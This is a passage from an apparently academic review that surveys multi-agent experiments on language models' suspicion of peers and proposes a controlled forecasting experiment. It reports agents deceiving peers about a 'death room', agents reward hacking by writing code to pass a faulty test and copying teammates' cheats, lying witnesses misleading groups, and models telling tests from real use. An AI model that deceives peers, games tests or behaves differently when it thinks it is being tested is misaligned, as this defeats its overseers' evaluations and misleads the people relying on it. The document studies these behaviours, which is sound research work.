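Most of these tests ask a model to win a game, and many tell it how its opponent thinks. The trials in which Zhang and Sarkar gave models a history of past moves come closer to showing what models do unprompted, because the prompts never mention levels of reasoning or suggest that the opponent is reasoning about the model. Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the opponent was thinking about Sonnet's choice in 6% of these trials, compared with 28% for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 66% for DeepSeek. All four models were more accurate in the trials where they wrote this. Sonnet was right in 40% of those trials and 19% of the rest, though the trials also differed in game and difficulty. A model that can follow ten steps of reasoning on request may therefore take none when it is given only a question and other agents' forecasts.

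A model that expects its peers to reason deeply does not necessarily expect them to lie. Players in the guessing game make no reports that could be false, so a guess of 0 is not evidence of whether a model trusts the other players. A rational peer's report depends on how it is rewarded. An agent that thinks its peers reason well should expect them to report truthfully under a proper scoring rule, but to exaggerate in a contest with a single prize. The high opinion of AI players that Kim found could therefore make a model either more or less suspicious of its peers, depending on how they are rewarded.

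## Experiments in which language models suspect their peers

A few recent experiments vary what language models believe about their peers, or record how models respond to honest peers. None of them measures how a false suspicion changes a model's forecast. The closest is an experiment whose prompt mentioned saboteurs when there were none.

### A warning about absent saboteurs

Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 copies of a language model to settle on one number. Each agent started with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, the agents each proposed a number, gave a public reason for it, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. Agreement was valid if all the honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

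In some runs without saboteurs, the prompt included a warning that the group might contain "Byzantine" agents, the computer-science term for members that behave arbitrarily or maliciously. With this warning, Qwen3-14B agents reached valid agreement in 59.1% of runs, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long. Most failed runs ended with no agreed number rather than a bad one.

These agents were honest but had reason to suspect one another, so the result looks like an anticipation effect. However, the comparison prompt encouraged trust. Berdoz and colleagues describe it as leaving out any mention of malicious agents, but the version in their appendix contains a statement that every agent is honest and the instruction "trust them!" The 16-point gap therefore combines any harm from the warning with any benefit from the reassurance. Separating the two would require a third prompt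 with no mention of honesty.

The two prompts also set different goals and voting instructions. Warned agents would lose if the game stopped while honest agents still held different numbers, whereas reassured agents would lose only if they ran out of time. A warned agent therefore had more reason to keep voting to continue, even if it trusted everyone. When voting, reassured agents had to check whether all the numbers matched, while warned agents had to judge whether the honest agents' numbers matched without knowing which agents were honest.

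Even if suspicion caused the gap, the size of the gap would be a poor measure of how much each agent changed. Suppose eight agents have reached the same number and at least six must vote to stop. If each does so with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the game ends in that round 96% of the time. At 70%, it ends only 55% of the time, so a moderate change in each agent nearly doubles the expected wait. Berdoz and colleagues also warned all the agents at once, so each agent was responding to peers whose messages may have changed too.

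The experiment measures agreement, not accuracy. The starting numbers were random and none was correct, so a proposal did not express a belief that could be misreported. Forecasters who took longer to agree might make better forecasts if they used the time to examine each other's reasons.

The follow-up *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) tested a classical remedy on 15 honest copies of a small Llama model. Before each agent chose its next number, a program removed the highest and lowest proposals from the list the agent saw. Without saboteurs, the agents reached agreement in six of ten runs when they saw every proposal, and in all ten when the program removed six proposals from each end. With two saboteurs, agreement rose from three runs out of ten to all ten, and with four, it rose from two to all ten.

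The filter resembles the trimmed mean discussed earlier, and it may work simply by showing every agent nearly the same proposals. In a group of 15 honest agents, removing 12 proposals leaves each agent with two or three from the middle of the range. Agents that see such similar numbers will tend to agree, whether or not they trust each other. Anand and Pappas warned the honest agents about possible saboteurs in every condition, so their results don't show whether the filter reduces the effect of a warning. They also note that saboteurs could evade the filter by staying within the range of the honest proposals. In forecasting, such a filter could also discard useful information, because an extreme report may come from the only agent that has it.

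### True warnings that agents doubted

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) studied how agents respond when a peer tells them something true and useful. Four agents, each running a different frontier model, chose among four rooms in a simulated world. Three rooms held food and the fourth was a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scored 2 points, two agents sharing one scored 1 each, and three or more scored nothing. An agent that entered the death room lost 1 point. One agent knew which room was the death room and could tell the others or keep quiet. The other three did not know that anyone had this information.

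Casey and colleagues classed the informed agent as deceptive in 73% of 392 runs, counting silence as deception. In 79 runs, the informed agent was honest and its warning reached the other agents, 237 in total. About half of them voiced doubt, for example by rejecting the warning or asking the informed agent to justify it. Of those who voiced doubt, 44% then entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest.

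The doubt was misplaced in these runs and would have been a poor policy in general. Informed agents usually deceived by proposing the death room to someone else or by saying nothing, and almost never by calling a safe room deadly. An agent that heard a warning therefore had good reason to believe it, even though most informed agents were deceptive. The same asymmetry applies to the peer who might always say "yes".

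The difference between 44% and 21% is only a correlation, because Casey and colleagues did not assign agents to doubt. An agent that had already chosen a room might object to a warning about it and then go there anyway. Casey and colleagues checked one version of this explanation and found that only 15 of the 237 agents had been assigned the death room when the first warning arrived, and that those 15 voiced doubt less often than the others. But the wording of a warning could still have affected both what listeners said and where they went. The rates also differed greatly between models. Grok 4.6 entered the death room in 92% of cases when it voiced doubt and 39% when it did not. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 75% and 10%. Neither model voiced doubt more than a dozen times.

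It is also unclear whether the agents thought the speaker was lying to keep a food room for itself, or thought it was sincere but could not know. Only the first is an expectation of shading. Casey and colleagues counted both as scepticism, and in a later experiment one agent expressed both. It asked how the speaker could know, since the rules said nobody could identify the room from outside, and then accused the speaker of a trick.

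We cannot tell from the agents' choices whether they thought the speaker was guessing or lying, because either belief makes the room named in the warning attractive. Suppose the other three agents each take one of the remaining rooms. If the speaker was guessing, the named room has a 25% chance of being deadly, so entering it alone is worth 1.25 points on average, compared with 0.5 for sharing one of the others. If the speaker was lying, the named room is safe and worth 2 points, compared with an average of a third of a point for sharing. An agent does better by entering the named room if it thinks the warning has less than a 45% chance of being correct. This may be why the doubters entered the death room more often than the 25% expected from a random choice.

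A second version of the game provides better evidence. Casey and colleagues told the uninformed agents that one of the four agents knew which room was deadly, without identifying that agent, and told the informed agent that the others knew this. The share of honest runs in which at least one agent entered the death room fell from 88% to 0.4%, or one run in 229. Clearer warnings cannot explain much of this fall, because in the original version at least one agent entered the death room in 81% of the runs in which the informed agent named it outright.

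The added sentence concerned what agents knew, not whether they were honest, so an agent could still have posed as the informed one and named a safe room. The agents' near-total trust therefore suggests that they had originally doubted mostly whether anyone could know the answer. However, an agent that thinks nobody can know the answer will take a confident claim to be a lie, so the added sentence also removes a reason to suspect dishonesty. An agent making forecasts may likewise distrust an honest peer simply because it does not know that the peer has seen a document it has not.

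The same change affected the speakers. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, from 90% to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100% to 18% for Claude Opus 5. Casey and colleagues suggest that the other agents pressed the informed one to identify itself, so it could no longer keep quiet and had to either tell the truth or lie. But the number of runs with outright false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these the informed agent denied knowing anything. Speakers thus seem to have changed their own reports based on what they expected their listeners to know, though in different directions for different models.

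Further runs showed that listeners can doubt one honest speaker much more than another. Casey and colleagues made an informed Qwen model more honest, either by adjusting its internal activations or by training it further. At the strongest setting, the adjusted model wrote longer warnings and 4% of its listeners voiced doubt, compared with 37% for the retrained model, which wrote short warnings. No agent entered the death room in the adjusted model's runs, but at least one did in 22% of the retrained model's runs. The retrained model also responded more slowly, so length may not be the only cause.

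### Seeing misconduct and expecting it

An agent may also imitate the misreporting it expects of others. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied a related kind of misconduct in 17 experiments. Agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. They had instructions not to write code just to pass a test, and to report any task they could not complete. Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated.

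Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions. In the first round, 33% cheated, although the record was still empty. This doesn't show that they cheated because they expected their teammates to, since the team instructions also contained a routine sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. In a later experiment, agents in teams of 7 and 256 with an empty record almost never cheated. Having teammates was therefore not enough to cause cheating, and the rise came from the sentence about visible tests.

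The result of Berdoz and colleagues may not be an effect of suspicion, since their two prompts differed in several sentences. *Not Just RLHF* (2026) also reports sensitivity to prompt wording. A language model gave in to anonymous peers' opposing views on 36% of 400 humanities questions, and on 81% when a closing line said that the peers agreed with each other. Adding names for the peers made no further difference.

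Seeing a teammate cheat had a much larger effect than belonging to a team. Of the agents that saw a record of a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Besides revealing what teammates are like, such a record supplies working code for passing the faulty test and shows that the system accepts cheats.

Some of Vaid's other comparisons separate these influences. Agents that saw a cheat marked as accepted copied it 96% of the time, which fell to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the decision. Approval therefore matters, but most agents still copied a cheat that had lost it. One likely reason is that the cheat showed them a method that works. Showing lone agents a working cheat with no author raised cheating from 4 to 12 out of 60, and presenting it as a teammate's accepted work did not change that rate. In another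 experiment, agents copied a cheat somewhat more often when it appeared as a teammate's work (84 of 84) than as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84), so other agents' conduct may have some influence of its own.

Vaid never told agents that their teammates would cheat without also showing them a cheat, so the experiments don't measure the effect of expectation alone. The closest test came when agents moved on to a second problem with an empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. The agents that had seen a cheat may have come to expect cheating from their teammates, but they had also learned that cheating works, and most had already cheated themselves. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so the notes passed on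 little of whatever the first agents had learned about their teammates.

Models also differed in how far they followed a bad example. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. When the record did not mark the cheat as accepted, an honest agent's team-chat message naming the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 to 18 out of 84. When the record did mark it as accepted, 82% still cheated after the same warning.

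### False evidence that honest agents pass on

Suspicion is sometimes warranted, and agents that trust too readily can do more damage than agents that trust too little. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five agents 120 puzzles about an object that moves from place to place. Each agent saw only some of the moves, but together they had enough information to work out where the object ended up. When all five were honest, most of the group found the right location in 72.5% of runs. When one important witness lied, this fell to 14.2%. In about half of the remaining runs, most of the group chose the location the liar wanted.

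Besides the liar, a second witness had seen the last move and reported it honestly. Even so, by the final round the other three agents endorsed the lie in 70.7% of their statements and the true report in 25.4%. This may be partly because each lie made the false location look more recent than the true one, so an agent that believed every report would choose it. The lie also continued to mislead the group after the liar left. In runs with GPT-5.5, the group found the truth in 93 of 120 cases when the key witness left without giving evidence, but in only 37 when it told its lie once and then left.

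The agents that repeated the lie were honest, since they reported what they believed. An agent that asks only whether its peers are sincere will therefore miss that several reports may come from one source. Suppose three peers say "yes" and the agent treats their reports as independent signals, each right 80% of the time. Starting from even odds, it should become 98% confident that the answer is "yes". If two of the peers are only repeating the third, its confidence should be 80%.

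Yan and colleagues told the agents in both conditions that at most one participant might be unreliable. Honest groups usually found the truth despite this mild warning, and it did not protect the other groups from the lie. Because every group received the warning, the experiment can't show what difference it made. With this warning, the puzzles were also harder than the low success rate suggests. By the researchers' own check, the reports in the deceptive runs fit two accounts, depending on which of the two witnesses is unreliable. An agent that had not seen the last move could not tell which account was right, so its best answer was that it did not know.

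Agents without evidence of their own came closer to that answer. Yan and colleagues had three extra agents read the discussion. A majority of them backed the false location in 18 runs, while a majority of the honest participants did so in 51. The two groups backed the true location about equally often, in 32 and 31 runs. When these observers joined the discussion, false majorities fell by 90%, but true majorities also became rarer. Their caution made the group more uncertain without producing more correct answers, which is useful if a wrong forecast is worse than no forecast.

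### Learning whom to trust

An agent can do better than general caution if it knows which peers have been reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave a model its peers' answers to five earlier questions before asking it a new one. When small models received everything at once, they learned to ignore the earlier answers and judge only the current ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore had the model first write a profile of each peer from the earlier rounds alone. It then received the new question, the peers' answers to it and its own profiles, but not the earlier rounds.

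Zhou and colleagues tested this with two kinds of peer groups. In the deceptive groups, one peer always gave the right answer and three gave wrong answers backed by subtly altered reasoning. In the honest groups, all four tried to answer correctly, but one was a much stronger model than the rest. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, when the peers also showed their reasoning. They did not train any of these four models for the task.

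| Model | Alone | Deceptive peers, no profiles | Deceptive peers, with profiles | Honest peers, no profiles | Honest peers, with profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-30B | 75.6% | 81.1% | 92.2% | 82.2% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 91.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 85.6% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87.8% | 87.8% | 98.9% | 85.6% | 86.7% |

One question is worth 1.1 percentage points, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. But all four models gained at least 5 points from the profiles when most of their peers were deceptive, and none lost accuracy when the peers were honest. So suspicion based on a peer's record seems much safer than suspicion based on a general warning. The results were less consistent on a second test of 40 difficult science questions. With honest peers, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 92.5% to 85% when it used profiles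 that had to name the most reliable peer.

Zhou and colleagues also reversed the roles, so that the peer with the good record gave a wrong answer. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy then fell by more than 40 points. In their earlier tests with two peers, the same reversal made the unreliable peer correct, so a model that trusted the record would reject a true report. This shows how much accuracy a model can lose when it discounts a peer's reports because of an outdated suspicion. However, the peers had earned their reputations, and every group in the main tests contained at least one reliable peer. No experiment tested a group of equally reliable agents in which the model had been led to suspect some of them.

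Agents can also learn about peers from each other. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), language models played a game in which one player can give up a small amount to give another a larger benefit, and no two players meet twice. The recipient then posts a public message about how the donor behaved. Agents identified and stopped helping players who persistently refused to help, and they filtered out false messages by checking them against their own experience.

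Zhu and colleagues prove that such messages can sustain cooperation if players care enough about the future. If helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the recipient's by 5, cooperation requires players to value the next round at least 20% as much as the current one. But mutual refusal to help is also an equilibrium. If everyone expects the messages to be false, nobody acts on them, so a good reputation brings no benefit and nobody has a reason to help. As with payments for agreement, a false suspicion can become true because everyone shares it.

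### Peers who agree too easily

Language models often side with a user or a majority against their own judgement, a tendency called sycophancy. Agents may reasonably expect sycophancy from their peers, and a developer can tell them which peers are most prone to it. When six models discussed a user's claim, giving each model a ranking of its peers' sycophancy raised the majority's accuracy by 10.5 percentage points. The group also sided with the user less often after the discussion.

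The models could therefore act on what they knew about their peers' tendencies. However, one version of the ranking was based on how often each model, when asked alone, endorsed a user's wrong answer, so the peers ranked most sycophantic were also those that had been wrong most often. A model could have used this ranking to judge its peers' competence without considering their motives. The ranking was also meant to be accurate, so the gain shows the benefit of justified discounting but not the harm of false suspicion.

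Sycophancy can also distort an honest agent's own report, if the agent keeps quiet because it expects disagreement to be unwelcome. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (Mansuri, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a group whose agents sometimes withhold dissent, come to believe an answer they have stated, or reconsider when they see a peer disagree. Discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if the rate of withholding stays below a critical value. That value is the net rate at which agents correct themselves, divided by the sum of that rate and the rate at which they come to believe answers they have stated. If the two rates are equal, agents must withhold less than half of their dissent. If agents come to believe their stated answers at three times the rate at which they correct themselves, the limit falls to a quarter.

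Mansuri and colleagues found that discussion helped less as withholding rose, as the model predicts, and that instructing agents not to withhold dissent increased the benefit. Turning off the models' step-by-step reasoning also increased the benefit, because reasoning made agents more likely to adopt the answers they had stated. These results matter for reputational shading, which earlier examples treated as a gap between an agent's report and a fixed belief. If an agent comes to believe what it has said, a report shaded to please suspicious peers can become its sincere view by the next round, and a test that compares its reports with its beliefs would then not detect the shading.

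This may depend on the task, since the models in Qian's opinion debates seldom changed their answers. However, one model, Qwen3.8-27B, often endorsed its earlier argument less strongly after a peer challenged it, while the probability it gave to its chosen option barely changed. An experimenter who recorded only the final choice would have missed the weaker endorsement.

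## An experiment that would isolate the effect

An experimenter could measure the anticipation effect directly by running one live agent alongside four peers whose honest reports were recorded beforehand, and changing only how those peers are described to the agent. The predictions for this proposed experiment come from the averaging model described earlier.

### The task and the conditions

Each question asks for a percentage in an invented place, such as the share of a town's households that own a bicycle. Each of the five forecasters sees its own random sample of 25 households. If 14 of them own a bicycle, the sample gives an estimate of 56%, with a typical error of about 10 points. Each peer reports the share in its sample, so its report is honest by construction, and the best estimate from all five samples is very nearly the mean of the five shares. The true percentages are between 30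 and 70, which keeps most answers away from the ends of the scale.

A model can't recall the answer for an invented town. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) used the next day's temperature in Boston for the same reason. But a model with no information about a quantity may adopt any number it sees. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found that one open-weight model ignored a suggested number when it could recall the true figure, but followed it almost completely when the quantity was invented. The private sample therefore gives the agent some evidence of its own to weigh against its peers' reports.

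The experimenter describes the same four peers in one of five ways:

- Honest: each peer reports the share in its sample.
- Nothing said: four other forecasters have samples of their own.
- Random errors: each peer tends to misread its sample by about 10 points, too high as often as too low.
- Shading: each peer wants the group's answer to be high and adds about 10 points.
- Compensation: forecasters in this pool have tended to add about 10 points, but these four have now learned this about one another and want the group's average to be right.

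The condition with no description is necessary because an assurance of honesty can change behaviour, which is a problem with the comparison prompt Berdoz and colleagues used. The random-error condition separates suspicion that peers are misreporting strategically from general doubt about their reports. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) makes the same distinction between judging whether a speaker is competent and judging whether it is benevolent. The compensation description deliberately leaves out what the peers will do with their knowledge. If the agent were told that they all report low, it would need no further reasoning, and the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models would predict the same answer.

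The experimenter crosses these descriptions with sealed or open reports and with two rewards, which makes 20 combinations. Under one reward, the agent's penalty is its own squared error. Under the other, it is the group's squared error plus 0.2 times its own. For a language model, such a reward is only a sentence in the prompt, so the experimenter first has to check that the model can act on it. For example, the experimenter can ask the model what it should report if the truth is 50 and all four peers have reported 60. Under the group reward, the correct answer is 43.3. Kader and Lee asked each of their models questions like this 25 times before collecting data. If a model cannot answer them, the experimenter cannot tell from its failure to compensate whether it trusts its peers.

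### Belief, expectation and report

For every question, the experimenter collects the agent's belief about the percentage, the average it expects its peers to report, and the report it submits to the group. A separate copy of the model, starting from the same prompt, gives each answer, because a single copy that had just stated a belief of 56% might report 56% to be consistent. When reports are open, the agent can see the peers' average, so instead of asking what average it expects, the experimenter asks how far it thinks that average is from what the peers' samples showed.

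If the agent's belief changes and its report changes with it, the agent is discounting. If only the report changes, in the opposite direction to the expected shading, the agent is compensating, which it should do only under the group reward. A report that changes in the same direction as the expected shading indicates imitation. Reputational shading is harder to recognise because, like compensation, it can lower the report without changing the belief. Unlike compensation, it should persist when reports are sealed and only the agent's own accuracy counts. It should also increase if the experimenter also tells the agent that a reviewer is looking for exaggerators.

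An agent's stated belief may not be its real one. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) proposes testing this by checking whether the agent's action helps to predict the truth once its stated belief is known. Here, the experimenter would predict the true percentage first from the stated beliefs alone, then from the stated beliefs and the public reports together. If the second set of predictions is more accurate, the agent knew something that its stated belief left out.

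Reading the model's written reasoning is a weaker substitute for asking these questions. The reasoning closely matched the moves in Zhang and Sarkar's games, but *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026) found that models gave the same justification for very different numbers. The models had to decide how much to trust a report about a coloured chip. One model treated the report as worthless because the reporter had no track record, while another gave the same reason for trusting it at 90%.

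### What the model predicts

The table shows the average change from the condition in which the agent hears that its peers are honest. It assumes that the agent seeks accuracy, believes what it hears about its peers and, when reports are open, gives all five samples equal weight.

| Description of the peers | Sealed, own accuracy: report | Sealed, group reward: report | Open, own accuracy: belief and report | Open, group reward: belief, then report |
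|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Shading (level 1) | 0 | −6.7 | −8.0 | −8.0, −13.3 |
| Compensation (level 2, level-k) | 0 | +4.4 | +5.3 | +5.3, +8.9 |
| Compensation (level 2, cognitive hierarchy, average level 1.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Random errors leave the averages unchanged but make open reports less informative. If the errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the total weight the agent gives its peers should fall from 80% to 67%. If the agent instead suspects its peers of shading their reports upward, it should keep that weight the same and lower its belief by a constant amount. An experimenter can distinguish the two effects by plotting the agent's beliefs against the peers' average.

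The table has no row for the condition with no description, because the theory does not predict how much a model distrusts its peers by default. Measuring that default distrust would be useful in itself, since the condition with no description is closest to how developers often use ensembles.

Under the group reward, the same formula covers every cell:

report = belief + ⅔ × (belief − peers' average).

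The last term is the average the agent expects when reports are sealed, or the average it sees when they are open. An agent that believes 56 and expects an average of 66 should report 49.3. If it sees an average of 56 but thinks this is 10 points too high, its belief falls to 48 and its report to 42.7. Because the formula uses each agent's own answers, it works even if the agent only partly believes the description. When report minus belief is plotted against average minus belief, the slope should be −⅔ for an accuracy-seeking agent, 0 for a truth-telling agent, which ignores the second term, and positive for an imitator.

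The weight is set at 0.2 so that every level reports a different number. At a weight of 0.12, five agents would exactly cancel the departure they expect, a response of −1. Successive levels would then depart by +10, −10, +10 and −10, and a level-2 agent would report the same number as a level-0 agent, violating the condition that Zhang and Sarkar set for measuring depth. Level 2 is easiest to tell from both level 0 and truthful reporting at a weight of about 0.19, where its departure is +5, halfway between them.

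### How many questions

Each question appears in every condition, so the experimenter can compare a model's answers to the same question. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends such paired comparisons because the difficulty of the question largely cancels out. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 points, the number of questions needed to detect a 3-point shift with 80% power at the 5% level is

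(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² / 3² ≈ 87.2,

or 88 questions. The standard deviation is a guess until a pilot has measured it. Testing five main comparisons at 1% each, to allow for the number of tests, raises the requirement to 130.

Part of that variation comes from randomness in the model's answers, which repetition reduces. Suppose this randomness accounts for 64 of the 100 units of variance. Asking each question four times in each condition would cut it to 16, so 46 questions would be enough. Miller advises against making the model less random instead, because that changes the behaviour under study. With 88 questions, four repetitions, three kinds of answer and 20 combinations, the full experiment needs 21,120 model calls.

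Using several wordings of each description would guard against results that depend on a single phrase, but answers to reworded versions of one question are not independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions when estimating uncertainty. It also compares two samples from the same unchanged model to confirm that the method finds no difference between them. The experiment proposed here would make the equivalent check by running the honest condition twice.

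The experimenter should also plot the individual shifts, because an average can hide very different patterns of response. A mean shift of −3 could come from a model that shades every report a little, or from one that usually ignores the warning and occasionally overreacts. When Arnold and colleagues warned one small OpenAI model that reports were not always accurate, its trust in the reports it assessed fell only from 0.83 to 0.77. But the share of reports it treated as worthless rose from 13% to 37% for reporters described as white, and from 34% to 72% for those described as Black.

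### Fitting the levels

The compensation condition is the best one for estimating depth. A level-1 agent takes the pool's past exaggeration at face value and reports 6.7 points low. A level-2 agent in the level-k model expects all four peers to have corrected for it and reports 4.4 points high. Let *y*ᵢ be the observed shift on question *i* and *s*ₖ the shift predicted for level *k*. If answers scatter normally around the prediction with standard deviation σ, the log-likelihood of level *k* is

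−Σᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *s*ₖ)² / 2σ² + a constant.

Maximum likelihood then picks the level whose predicted shift is closest to the model's average shift. With 88 questions and a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has a standard error of about 1.1 points. That is precise enough to distinguish levels 0 to 3 from one another and, with less margin, level 3 from truthful reporting. Identifying level 4, which predicts a shift of only +2.0, would require more data.

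If a model reasons to different depths on different questions, the likelihood for each answer becomes a weighted sum over the levels:

*L* = Πᵢ Σₖ πₖ × *N*(*y*ᵢ; *s*ₖ, σ²),

where πₖ is the share of answers at level *k* and *N* is the normal density. The level-k model estimates these shares freely. The cognitive hierarchy model derives both the shares and the predicted shifts from the average level τ, so it has far fewer parameters. The experimenter should fit both on half the questions and compare them on the other half, where the level-k model's extra freedom gives it no automatic advantage.

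Reports alone cannot always distinguish one kind of agent from another. At τ = 1.5, all cognitive hierarchy players from level 2 upwards report their beliefs, as a truth-telling agent does. The shading condition separates them, because the accuracy-seeking players report 6.7 points low there and the truth-telling agent's report does not change. Agents' stated expectations provide a further check, since a level-2 agent in the level-k model should expect its peers to report 6.7 points low, while a level-2 agent in the cognitive hierarchy should expect no departure on average.

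### Obedience, recall and awareness of the test

A model might lower its number because a warning about exaggeration sounds like an instruction to be cautious. The most direct check is to tell the agent that its peers subtract 10 points. An agent that compensates for its peers would then report 6.7 points high, while one that treats the warning as an instruction may still report low. Another check is to keep the warning the same but raise the weight on the agent's own accuracy from 0.2 to 1, which shrinks the predicted shift under the group reward from −6.7 to −1.5 points. The experiment should also include an irrelevant description of the peers, since Arnold and colleagues found that even calling a reporter left-handed made some models more likely to disregard the report.

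Models may also reproduce the results of an experiment described in their training data. In Bose's experiment, scripted peers gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, as in Asch's study of conformity. gpt-oss-120B never followed them when the prompt did not name Asch's study, but followed them 83% of the time when it did. With the study named, the rate was only 39% in a version that used invented symbols. Naming the study hardly changed the answers of two Llama models in either version. A test of anticipation should therefore leave terms such as "level-k", "strategic" and "compensation" out of its prompts, and then add them in a separate condition to see whether they change the results.

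The opposite failure is that a model does not respond to the description. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer. A hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" still raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about 0.44 on average, enough to raise a probability of 50% to 61%. Hints from sources with a stated accuracy of zero also made the models favor the suggested answer. These models had 2 to 4 billion parameters, and larger ones may be better at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones. But if a model shows no discounting with open reports, the experimenter has to check its stated expectations before concluding that it trusts its peers.

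Models can often tell a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts as one or the other. Given one transcript of each kind, the models ranked the test transcript as more likely to be a test 76% to 89% of the time. The main danger is that a prompt about dishonest peers may look more like a test than a prompt about honest ones. The experiment could not then separate the effect of suspecting peers from the effect of suspecting a test. To prevent this, the experimenter can give finished transcripts to fresh copies of the model, ask whether each comes from a test, and reword the descriptions of the peers until the conditions score alike. The best questions differ between models, so the experimenter should use a pilot to choose them for each one.

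False descriptions may themselves make a model suspicious. The experimenter can avoid them by borrowing from Choo and colleagues' markets. The peers add 10 points in half of the groups, and the agent is told only that there is a 50% chance of this. An agent that expects an average departure of 5 points should report 3.3 points low. Its answers in the groups with honest peers then measure the harm from reasonable but mistaken suspicion.

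### Testing remedies

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) lists two broad defences against strategic participants: reputation records and rules that make truthful reporting the best choice. The experiment can test both by adding conditions to the shading description.

The simplest remedy is to have each agent submit a sealed report before it sees the others, and to average only these first reports. If the agent is rewarded for its own accuracy, the predicted shift falls from −8 to 0. Sealing helps much less under the group reward, where the agent should still report 6.7 points low. The group loses no accuracy in this task, because the mean of five independent samples is the best estimate. In real forecasting, where some agents have better evidence than others, the experimenter would also have to measure how much accuracy the group loses.

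Using the median instead of the mean should help in that case. Suppose estimates have normal errors of 10 points and the rest of the group reward stays the same. An agent that expects its peers to add 10 points then does best by reporting about 3.3 points low, half as much as it would under the mean.

A third group of conditions gives the agent a truthful record of its peers' past reports alongside the correct answers. Five past reports from each of four honest peers should be enough, because 20 reports whose errors average zero favour honesty over a 10-point bias by about 22,000 to 1. Even an agent that began 99% sure of the bias should end up more than 99% sure that the peers are honest. If its own reports stay low after that, uncertainty about the peers cannot be the reason, unless the agent thinks they have recently become dishonest.

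Arnold and colleagues' results suggest that showing a model whether past reports were true sets its trust more accurately than instructions do. Telling models to treat a reporter's description as irrelevant led them to treat 63% to 93% of reports as worthless. When one model learned after each round whether the report had been true, its average trust rose from 0.51 to 0.76 over 12 rounds, close to the true reliability of 0.8. But telling the same model that its trust ratings would be scored, without showing it any outcomes, made it treat nearly every report as worthless. The experimenter should therefore keep the wording about scores identical in every condition with the same reward.

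A remedy that restores trust is harmful if the peers really are dishonest. Each remedy therefore needs a second run that measures the group's error when the recorded peers do add 10 points. In the condition with records, the agent can be compared with a simple formula from *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), which weights each speaker by how well its earlier public reports matched the outcome. An agent that does worse than this formula is not using the record well.

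### A version with a judge

The same method can be applied to debate. The experimenter first asks a model privately which of two answers it believes and how confident it is, and then assigns it that side. The experimenter fixes the opponent's statements in advance, so that they argue for the other answer but contain no false claims. The model is told one of three things about such opponents: that they make false claims in 30% of debates, that they do so in 90%, or that they often make honest mistakes. It writes an opening statement before seeing the opponent's and a reply afterwards.

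The main measures are how far the debater's stated confidence exceeds its private confidence, how many of its factual claims lack support in the source material, and how much of its reply is devoted to checking the opponent. The experimenter also asks the debater how much it expects the judge to discount what it says. The answer helps show whether the debater exaggerates because it distrusts its opponent or because it expects the judge to distrust everyone.

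In the earlier example of exposing a lie, with a judge who is right 60% of the time and an exposure cost of 0.15, honesty is no longer the debater's better strategy once it thinks its opponent is more than two thirds likely to lie. The 90% description should therefore make debaters less honest, but the 30% description should not. If the judge is right 80% of the time, neither description should make them less honest. The experimenter has to tell the debater these figures, or let it learn them in practice rounds, because the prediction depends on how accurate the debater thinks the judge is.

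The debates then go to judges, half of whom are warned about exaggeration. Comparing the four combinations of warned and unwarned debaters and judges shows whether the damage comes from the debaters, the judges or both. In Choo and colleagues' markets, it came from the people who read the prices. A debate could likewise fail because of its judges, even if the debaters' arguments stayed the same.

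### Results that would refute the hypothesis

The experimenter should fix the criteria before collecting data. The hypothesis is that a given model shows the anticipation effect, and it can be tested only if the description of the peers changes what the model expects them to report. A reasonable threshold is that the model expects its peers' reports to be at least 7 points higher than when it is told they are honest, and that it answers the questions about the reward correctly. If the hypothesis is true, the model's report under sealed group reward should then be at least 4.7 points low, and its belief with open reports at least 5.6 points low. If both shifts are smaller than 3 points in either direction, the hypothesis is false for that model in this task.

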